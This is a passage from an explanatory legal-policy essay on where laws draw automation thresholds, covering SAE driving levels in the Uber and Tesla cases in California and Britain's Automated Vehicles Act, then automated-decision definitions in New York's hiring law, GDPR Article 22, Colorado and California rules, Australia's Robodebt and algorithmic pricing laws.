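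The federal government draws the same line for crash reporting. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve level 2 features or "automated driving systems", SAE's term for levels 3 to 5. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 widened the difference between the two groups. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* explains that companies no longer have to report a level 2 crash just because the car needed a tow. They must still report it if somebody died or went to hospital, if an airbag inflated, or if the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. The requirements for automated driving systems are broader and include crashes after which the car only needed a tow.

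The lighter duty can be defended on practical grounds, because millions of cars have level 2 features and a company may know little about a minor crash in a customer's car. But it also means that nobody can fairly compare level 2 features with automated driving systems by counting reports. The classifications in the reports have also been unreliable, since NHTSA found that companies had reported level 2 features as automated driving systems and vice versa.

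Rules that start at level 3 can also cover too much. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' lobby group, objected that California's draft rules suited fleets of driverless taxis but not cars that people own. A customer's car with a feature for traffic jams would face the same rules as a robotaxi, and its maker might have to report where and how the customer drives. The group asked the DMV to exclude all privately owned cars. That would have solved the privacy problem but left a large gap in the rules, since a software fault is just as dangerous in a private car as in a taxi.

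### Uber's test cars

In December 2016 Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in Volvos that drove themselves while an employee sat behind the wheel. It had not applied for a testing permit. Under the 2014 rules, which Autoblog (2014) reproduced, a permit cost only $150 for ten vehicles and twenty drivers, though a company also needed $5 million of insurance.

Uber argued that its cars were outside the definition because they could not yet drive safely without a person monitoring them, and so lacked the capability that the 2012 law described. Uber compared them to Teslas with Autopilot, which needed no permit.

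Uber's reading was fair if the definition was taken alone, but it would have exempted almost every test car from the permit requirement, because cars still being tested nearly always need monitoring. The law also required a person in the driver's seat to monitor the car during tests, which makes sense only if the law covers cars that still need monitoring. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week after the launch. Uber moved its cars to Arizona and returned to California with a permit in March 2017.

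A year later, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking away. A supervised prototype can be dangerous because it drives well enough for the supervisor's attention to drift.

SAE and California have since closed most of the gap. SAE's 2021 edition explains that a feature intended for level 4 does not drop to level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of rules the state approved in April 2026, likewise provides that a human monitor's presence does not affect whether a test vehicle is autonomous. It also extends the definition to vehicles "designed with the goal" of operating at level 3 or above, even if they cannot do so yet.

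The first sentence of the new wording requires a vehicle to be "capable of operating" without a person's control or monitoring, and the phrase about goals appears only in the second. A company with an unfinished system could still argue, much as Uber did, that its vehicle doesn't meet the requirement in the first sentence. The DMV would have the better case, because such a strict reading would give the phrase about goals no effect.

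### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla sells a feature called Full Self-Driving (FSD) that steers, changes lanes and stops at traffic lights on city streets. Tesla classifies it as level 2 because the driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. In letters to the DMV in 2020 and 2021, Tesla argued that customers using an early version were not testing an autonomous vehicle. The DMV accepted this at first, but told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering.

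The dispute depends on whether the level describes the software in a customer's car today or the product Tesla is trying to build. Tesla has a strong case if the level describes today's software, which it instructs drivers to supervise constantly. Its case is much weaker if the level describes the intended product, because since 2016 the company has been promising cars that need no supervision. SAE ties the level to the "production design intent" of a feature. That phrase works well for a test car, whose finished version customers will buy later, but it is less clear for software that is already on sale and that the maker intends to turn into something else through updates.

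California allows only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees to operate its autonomous test vehicles, so if FSD were an unfinished level 4 feature, Tesla's customers would be unauthorised test drivers.

In July 2025 Tesla began a ride service in California with a driver in every car. It told the state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses such services, that it had completed more than 40,000 rides by late 2025 and that almost all of them used FSD. In early 2026 Tesla confirmed that it was operating under a charter permit and did not have the permits for an autonomous service. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that a commission official compared the service to an Uber driver switching on FSD. Tesla's service is not subject to the reporting duties that apply to Waymo, which runs taxis with no driver.

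Tesla's competitors asked the commission to intervene. Uber, which had once argued that its cars were not autonomous because they had safety drivers, now wanted a clear legal separation between driver assistance and autonomous vehicles, with rules on how companies describe driver assistance. Tesla opposed this. Waymo wanted companies to notify passengers and get their consent before every trip in a level 2 car. Tesla (2026) accepted advance notice but objected to Waymo's version, saying that customers already consent when they sign up for Tesla's app. Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) notes that tougher rules for level 2 services would affect Tesla's existing business but not Waymo's, so both companies had a commercial interest in the positions they took.

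In June 2025, Tesla started a service in Austin, Texas, with nobody in the driver's seat and an employee in the passenger seat. It reported crashes from that service to NHTSA as crashes of an automated driving system. Tesla was using closely related software in similar cars at level 2 in one state and above level 2 in another. The difference between the two uses matters because a person in the driver's seat can steer.

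### The same car, declared twice

Suppose a company runs a car in San Francisco with an employee behind the wheel and a passenger in the back. The software steers, brakes and watches for hazards, and the employee has to intervene about once a day. The company could declare the software either a finished level 2 feature or a level 4 feature still in testing. The table applies only if regulators accept the declaration.

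| | Declared level 2 | Declared level 4, in testing |
|---|---|---|
| State testing permit | None | $3,600 for up to ten cars and twenty drivers, plus proof of $5 million to pay claims and a written safety case |
| Person behind the wheel | Anyone with the right licence | Someone the company has certified as competent |
| Charging the passenger | Legal with a charter permit | Illegal during testing |
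| The car runs a red light | Police can ticket the driver | Police can send the company a notice of noncompliance |
| A crash hurts nobody, no airbag inflates, and a truck tows the car away | No federal report | Federal report |
| Regular data for the DMV | None under the autonomous-vehicle rules | Mileage and system failures, among other things |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The police notices began in July 2026, and a manufacturer has 72 hours to respond to one, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The same rules let the DMV limit the size of a company's fleet or where it drives.

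Civil liability depends less closely on the level. At level 2 the driver is the obvious person to blame, but the maker can be liable too. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. A level 4 design does not always protect the person behind the wheel from prosecution. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

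Almost every row of the table gives the company a reason to choose level 2. But a company can't run a taxi without a driver at level 2, and driverless taxis are where most of the money is. A company that wants to remove the driver in California has to enter the permit system and, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy a light vehicle commercially. Choosing level 2 therefore only postpones these requirements, but it does so while the software still makes mistakes that a person has to catch.

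### What drivers hear in a product's name

A product's name doesn't change its level, but it may affect whether drivers do what the level requires of them. In a survey published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, asked 2,005 American drivers about five level 2 systems, giving the systems' names but not their makers. When the name was "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, while no more than 33 percent thought so for any other name. Six percent thought it would be fine to take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 percent for the other systems.

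Autopilot was also by far the most famous of the five, so news coverage may account for some of the difference. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided this problem in 2020 by inventing names. Researchers introduced 90 people to the same level 2 system, calling it "AutonoDrive" for some and "DriveAssist" for others. In the AutonoDrive group, 42 percent thought the name suggested that the car could drive itself, compared with 11 percent in the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group also overestimated what the system could do. However, the researchers had told the DriveAssist group more about the system's limits, so the experiment shows the effect of a whole sales message, not of a name alone.

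Experience with a system also affects how drivers see it. In a 2022 Insurance Institute survey of about 600 regular users of three level 2 systems, 53 percent of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The name "Super Cruise" suggests an improved cruise control, but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on many roads, which may have impressed them more than the name did.

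California first tried to regulate these names in 2016. Automotive Fleet reported that the DMV's draft rules would have stopped companies from advertising systems that need a human monitor as "self-driving" or "autonomous". CleanTechnica's *California DMV Issues Draft Regulation Demanding Tesla Stop Using Terms Autopilot, Self-Driving* (2016) quotes Tesla's reply that Autopilot does not make a car autonomous, just as an aircraft's autopilot does not make an aircraft autonomous. This is true of aircraft, but airline pilots train for years and know what an autopilot cannot do, while a car buyer may know the word only from films.

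California's Senate Bill 1398, passed in 2022 and in force since January 2023, bars makers and dealers from naming or marketing a level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the car is autonomous. The law uses SAE's scale to define its scope, so a maker that declares a feature to be level 2 becomes subject to this restriction.

The state's main case against Tesla relied on older, broader rules against false advertising, which apply to every licensed carmaker and dealer. The DMV accused Tesla of breaking them in July 2022. One advertisement had described trips that required no action from the person in the driver's seat. According to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, the DMV maintained that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still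 could not.

An administrative law judge agreed and recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings that both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, but gave Tesla time to correct the problem before any penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and so avoided a suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

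The case took more than three years and did not change the level of any Tesla. But the DMV could bring it without settling the argument about design intent, because it only had to compare what Tesla told customers with what the cars could do.

### Critics and defenders of the scale

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that the boundary at level 3 is a loophole. A company can call an immature automated system level 2 and let customers supervise it on public roads without the permits and training that professional testers need. They say regulators should look at how the software behaves and what the company is developing, and reject the label if it does not fit. They also point out that people are bad at supervising a system that rarely fails, so telling drivers to pay attention offers less protection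 than it seems to.

For liability, Widen and Koopman would replace the six levels with four modes: conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing. A separate testing mode would settle Uber's case, because a prototype would be in that mode even if its driver had to watch the road. Tesla's case would still require someone to decide when customers are helping to develop a product rather than using a finished one.

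Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who helped SAE develop the levels, argues that a company offering automated driving is in effect the driver and should accept the responsibility. He wants regulators and the public to ask whether the company deserves their trust, partly by checking whether it explains its approach to safety and keeps its promises. They can learn little about this from a vehicle's automation level. SAE cites an earlier essay by Smith to discourage loose use of the word "control", which can mean different things to an engineer and a court.

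SAE argues that critics blame a vocabulary for how others use it. J3016 contains no safety requirements, and SAE warns that a feature's level is no basis for calling it unsafe. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a committee representative compared the document to a constitution, which fixes the basic terms while other groups write detailed standards consistent with them. SAE's own magazine called the scale "perpetually controversial" in *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* (2021). The scale has nevertheless given engineers, journalists and officials in many countries a common language, and researchers have proposed similar levels for AI agents.

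This is a good defence of SAE, but it doesn't help the regulators who borrowed its scale, because a classification that outsiders cannot verify is a poor basis for deciding who needs a permit. California has responded with 2026 rules that let its DMV disagree with the maker and classify a vehicle using any relevant information. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department added examples, such as manufacturer demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media coverage, to make the rule clearer. Officials still cannot measure a level, but they can compare a company's declaration with what its executives promise and what its cars do.

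### Britain's legal test

In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have set federal rules for automated vehicles and limited what states could require, but a similar bill stalled in the Senate. In February 2026 a House subcommittee advanced a new bill with the same name, but Congress had still not passed a general statute on automated driving. NHTSA can order recalls of cars with dangerous defects, whatever their level of automation. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA had found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

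Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use SAE's levels. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test". The maker must have designed the vehicle to travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government must set out principles for judging safety, and the Act requires them to aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers.

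The maker's intent still matters, but officials also judge whether the car can do what its maker intends. Once the car is authorised, a company is responsible for how it drives, and a person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives while the feature is on. That person may still have to take over when the car signals, and remains responsible for things like insurance.

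A company can avoid all this by not applying. Its car would then be an ordinary car with a driver who is responsible for everything, as at level 2 in California. But the Act limits how the company could market that car. It allows the government to reserve certain words for authorised vehicles, and in 2025 the government proposed a list that included "self-driving" and "driverless". The Act also makes it an offence for a business to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

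## "Algorithm" and "automated decision": how much of a decision must a computer make?

A recruiter who follows a computer's ranking of job applicants is like the driver of a level 2 car, in that software does most of the work but a person is officially in charge. Laws on automated decisions have to set how much of the work a computer must do before special duties apply, and their thresholds range from the whole decision to almost any help with it. As with driving automation, the regulated organisation usually knows best how person and machine divide the work, and it can change the division to stay out of scope.

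### Why "algorithm" is too broad for a statute

To a computer scientist, an algorithm is any finite sequence of precise steps that turns an input into an output, whether or not a computer carries them out. Long division is an algorithm, and so is a paper form that gives job applicants two points for a degree and one for each year of experience, and rejects anyone with fewer than five points.

In public debate, "algorithm" usually means opaque software that judges people. In August 2020, students in London chanted against "the algorithm" after England's exam regulator replaced cancelled exams with a formula that adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. Nearly 40 percent of grades came out lower than the teachers had proposed, and the government dropped the formula within days. The formula used fairly ordinary statistics. The students objected because their school's history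 could lower their own grades, which would have been just as unfair if clerks had done the sums by hand.

A statute using the technical meaning of "algorithm" would cover most office work, while the public meaning is hard to apply because software can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Legislators therefore turned to "automated decision system", which shifts attention from the procedure to what people do with it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2019 but never passed, kept the popular word in its title but regulated "automated decision systems" in its text. By 2024 the European Union and Colorado had passed laws about "artificial intelligence", which made coverage depend partly on technique again.

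### New York's task force and the spreadsheet

New York City tried to regulate its own agencies first. According to *Automated Decision System Task Force* (Greyerbiehl, 2019), the original bill would have made them publish the source code of their automated decision systems. The city administration objected that this would violate contracts with vendors, so the Council created a task force to study the subject instead.

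Local Law 49 of 2018 defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that agencies use to make decisions or help make them. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) found that this definition arguably included internet searches and spreadsheets. Its report gives the example of an employee who adds up figures in a spreadsheet with a formula and looks at the total. Read literally, the definition covers that spreadsheet as well as a machine-learning model that predicts which children are at risk of abuse.

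Some members wanted to keep the broad definition because a narrower one might exclude systems that deserved scrutiny. Others thought the broad one would distract the city from the systems the law was about and make any recommendation impossible to carry out. The members spent months on alternatives but never agreed on one. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes a member from outside government who denied that the breadth had been an obstacle and argued that a spreadsheet should sometimes count, depending on its context and purpose.

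The member had a point, since a spreadsheet used to decide who gets a housing voucher matters more than a neural network used to sort photographs of potholes. But an official compiling a list of systems can't check the purpose of every spreadsheet in the city. The task force recommended a set of questions for ranking systems by priority, including how complex a system is, how easily officials can explain it and how much it could affect someone's liberty or finances.

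The Council then tried a narrower definition. The City of New York's *Local Law 35 of 2022* (2022) requires agencies to report their "algorithmic tools" every year. According to the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a tool must use machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method, and it must make or assist policy decisions that materially affect the public. In testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024), city official Alex Foard said that some of these tools are not AI and that some of the city's AI does not meet the definition.

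For 2025, 19 agencies reported 86 tools and 39 reported none. One of the 86 helps the child welfare agency choose about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 yearly investigations for an extra quality check. It ranks cases by the predicted risk of severe harm, but the staff who do the checks never see the scores. The inventory has made tools like this public, though nobody knows how complete it is. City & State (2026) reported that the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, was still concerned in August that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools.

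### The hiring law, clause by clause

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids private employers from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Penalties run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

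The audit compares how often people of different sexes, races and ethnicities pass the screen. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows employers to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if they publish the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

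Almost every phrase in the law's definition removes something from its scope. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defined several of the phrases more precisely:

| Phrase | Meaning under the law and the 2023 rules | An example outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| "Derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" | The software predicts or classifies, and a computer at least partly chose the inputs and their weights | A points formula that a manager wrote |
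| "Simplified output" | A score, tag, ranking or recommendation | A transcript of a video interview |
| "Substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | The output decides alone, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules other conclusions | A score that counts as much as the interview |
| "Employment decision" | Screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion | Firing, pay and shifts |
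| "Candidate for employment" | Someone who has applied for a specific position | Someone a recruiter's search software never suggested |

After public comments, the department narrowed the definition of the tool in December 2022, then widened the meaning of "machine learning" in the final version. It did so by dropping a requirement that developers had refined the software with techniques such as cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training. Software is still out of scope if a person writes the formula and chooses its weights, even if that formula is more biased than any a computer would have learned.

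The test for "substantially assist or replace" excludes the most tools. Suppose an employer gives a software score 40 percent of the weight in a screening decision, an interview 30 percent and references 30 percent. The score outweighs each of the others, so the employer needs an audit. If the employer raises the interview to 40 percent and cuts references to 20, it no longer needs one, though the software and the weight of its score are unchanged. On a literal reading, an employer could combine scores from two programs at 50 percent each, with no person involved, and avoid auditing either. A court might well treat the two programs as one tool. Most recruiters do not assign percentages to their criteria, so an employer has to estimate afterward which one mattered most.

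The test applies to each screening step separately. In the department's example, a tool that screens résumés and schedules interviews needs an audit even though people make the final choice. The law therefore covers much of automated hiring, as long as the employer admits that the score decides who gets past that step. Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm advising employers, read the final rules as apparently letting employers use a tool without an audit whenever its output falls outside the three listed cases.

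### 391 employers and 18 audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues studied the law in practice five months after enforcement began in July 2023. They recruited 155 Cornell students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for published audits and for notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers to ask about any documents the students had missed. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

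The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without an audit might use no such software, might have sent its notices by email, or might have decided that its software did not "substantially assist" anyone. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

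The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer that sees one in its audit has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

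Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report put the share using applicant-tracking software above 98 percent. That software does not always score people, so the true gap is smaller than the difference between the two figures. They also cite research on how industry lobbying shaped the law's definition of a tool and its lack of attention to disability and age.

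Weak enforcement explains part of the result. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, and it has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement would catch employers that publish defective audits, but it is much harder to challenge an employer that says its recruiters decide for themselves.

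The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) reuses the terms "algorithmic tool" and "automated employment decision tool" from earlier city laws. It orders a study of how these tools affect the city's own employees, including in their daily work. "Automated employment decision tool" covers only screening for jobs and promotions. The study can cover other tools only if they are "algorithmic tools", a term limited to tools whose decisions affect the public.

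### Spam filters, calculators and databases

Laws often narrow a broad definition by listing things it does not cover. Local Law 144 excludes junk email filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators, spreadsheets, databases and data sets. A 2023 California law that requires an inventory of high-risk systems in state government defines an "automated decision system" in nearly the same words and exempts spam filters, calculators and databases, among other things.

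A list of excluded tools reassures people who fear that the law will cover their email, but it can leave unclear whether a listed tool is still exempt when someone uses it to make a decision. New York's exclusion covers tools that do not support decisions and do not materially affect people, "including, but not limited to" the items on the list. This could be read as exempting every spreadsheet. A reading that fits the grammar better treats the listed items as examples of harmless tools, so a spreadsheet that ranks applicants would not be exempt. Colorado's 2024 law on AI settled the question by exempting calculators and spreadsheets only if they are not a substantial factor in an important decision. That wording is clearer, but it makes the list nearly redundant, because a tool that plays no such role was never in scope.

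California's inventory shows that including a list in a definition does not settle what the rest of the definition means. In 2025 the state's technology department reported that nearly 200 state bodies had told it they used no high-risk automated decision systems. The prison department was among them, although it scores prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend. As in New York, the bodies that had to report interpreted the definition themselves.

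The complaint that started in the task force has come up again over newer bills. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the New York City Council's latest definitions of "AI model" and "chatbot" could cover routine office software.

### From "solely" to "facilitates"

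The best-known test of human involvement is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The article does not mention AI, and it applies to a simple formula as much as to a neural network.

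"Solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not explain the calculation in detail because it considered it a trade secret, and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have been responsible, because the bank could say that its loan officer had made the decision, and SCHUFA, which alone knew how the score worked, could say that the bank had.

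The ruling closes a serious gap, but it makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score could count as an automated decision if one bank routinely follows it, but not if another gives it little weight. Similarly, under New York's hiring law, two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit.

American rules set the threshold at very different points. The table shows how five of them, and Article 22, would apply to a hiring decision in which a software score counts for 30 percent and an interview for 70 percent, assuming that each rule covers the employer.

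| Rule | What the computer must do | The 30 percent score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Make the decision alone | Outside, unless the interview is a formality |
| California privacy rules, 2025 | Replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Outside, if the interviewer understands the score and can depart from it |
| New York City hiring rules, 2023 | Decide alone, outweigh every other criterion, or overrule other conclusions | Outside |
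| Colorado's AI law, 2024 | Be a "substantial factor", which means assisting the decision and being able to change its outcome | Covered |
| Colorado's replacement, 2026 | Materially influence the decision | Probably covered |
| California civil rights rules, 2025 | Make the decision or "facilitate" a person's decision | Covered |

Two California agencies wrote rules in the same year, and the privacy agency defined automated decisions narrowly while the civil rights agency defined them broadly. The privacy agency's drafts had covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, but the agency removed this after businesses objected. Its rules require businesses to notify people, explain decisions and often offer an opt-out, and they apply to existing uses from January 2027. The civil rights rules mainly clarify that existing laws against discrimination apply to software. A broad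 definition adds less of a burden there, because an employer that treats everyone fairly has little new to do.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk AI systems and to assess their impact. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new law, which starts in January 2027, regulates "automated decision-making technology", the older term, instead of AI. Its duties are lighter, mostly requiring notices, explanations and a chance of human review.

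California's 2026 law on firing, SB 947, uses two thresholds. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone, and an employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the output and must notify the employee. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, partly because it would have required notices about even innocuous tools. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that employers' groups attacked SB 947's "overly broad definitions" and that Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The two thresholds make it harder for employers to avoid every duty by adding a reviewer, but "primarily" will raise the same questions as New York's rules about how much weight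 the output carries.

### Robodebt: mass harm by division

All these tests concern how much of a decision the computer makes. Some laws also set a minimum for how sophisticated the computer must be, and an Australian scheme shows what such a minimum can exclude.

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits according to what people earn each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared what recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. The public called the scheme Robodebt.

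A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate an undeclared A$1,000 for every fortnight on benefits, and the government would demand money back. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have.

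Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before, but they had also checked with employers and looked at payslips. Automation shifted that work to recipients, who might need payslips from years earlier, and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. It conceded in court in 2019 that one such debt had no legal basis, and later refunded or cancelled the debts. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023 and heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

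None of the laws in this section applied in Australia, but their definitions can be tested against the method used in Australia's Robodebt scheme. In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised its definition of an AI system to describe a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words, and so did Colorado's 2024 law. Robodebt produced decisions from inputs, but it did not infer how, because officials had given it the formula.

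The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, also exclude basic data processing and simple predictions. One example is estimating how long a customer's request will take by averaging how long past requests took, which is a more complex calculation than dividing a year's income by 26.

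| Definition | Does income averaging fit? |
|---|---|
| New York City task force law, 2018 | Yes: a computer processes data and makes or assists decisions |
| New York City hiring rules, 2023 (the part about technique) | No: people chose the input and wrote the formula |
| OECD, 2023 | Almost certainly not: the system applies a rule instead of inferring one |
| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | No |
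| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if no official really reviewed the debt, though a law could authorise the process with safeguards |

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits. Robodebt had this purpose, but it would not count as high-risk because it does not meet the Act's definition of AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have been more likely to cover Robodebt because its definition of AI included "statistical approaches".

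The exclusion is reasonable in part because many of the Act's duties, such as checking the quality of training data, make no sense for a system that has none. Robodebt was also already illegal under Australian social security law, and officials went ahead despite warnings from government lawyers. But other duties for high-risk systems would have been useful, including testing for accuracy before launch and giving staff the power to override the output, and these make as much sense for a formula as for a neural network. Any test of technique strict enough to exclude ordinary spreadsheets will probably also exclude future systems like Robodebt.

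### The reviewer who always agrees

If a law applies only to decisions made without enough human involvement, a company can avoid it at little cost by paying someone to approve a thousand rejections in an afternoon and then describing the software as advisory. In 2022 the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms, along with experiments on how people use algorithmic advice. He found that people are generally bad at recognising when the advice is wrong, and that they sometimes override it in ways that make decisions less accurate or more biased. Green concluded that these policies can make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame from the officials who chose it to the employee who approved its output.

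Defenders of the test reply that a law can require the review to be genuine. EU data protection authorities have advised since 2017 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and that the reviewer must have authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam applied this to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic. California's privacy rules now count human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

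These requirements address approvals given with little or no review. They do not solve Green's main problem, because a trained and conscientious reviewer with full authority may still follow bad advice. The agreement rate is also weak evidence, since a reviewer who accepts 99 percent of recommendations may be rubber-stamping them or carefully checking a very good tool. To tell which, a regulator would need to give reviewers some cases with known errors and count how many they catch.

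Robodebt also offers some evidence for human review. When officials still phoned employers, they could find out that someone had worked for only half the year. The extra information helped more than the presence of a person, because an official who looked only at the averaged figure would have approved the same false debt.

### Prices set by an algorithm

Laws on pricing mostly avoid the question of human involvement, and some have returned to the word "algorithm". New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It defines an algorithm as a computational process that uses a set of rules to define a sequence of operations, which is close to the computer scientist's meaning and would cover a spreadsheet. The law's scope is limited mainly by the requirement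 for personal data, so it covers a shop that charges a customer more because of their shopping history but not one that lowers the price of bread every evening by a formula. A retailers' association argued that the compulsory notice violated free speech, but a federal judge dismissed its case in October 2025.

A 2025 amendment to California's antitrust law applies when competitors use a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The amendment defines this as "any methodology" that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The definition mentions software only as an example, so it could cover landlords who fixed their rents with a shared paper table. "Algorithm" has its full technical breadth here, which causes little overreach because an agreement to fix prices is harmful however the participants calculate them.

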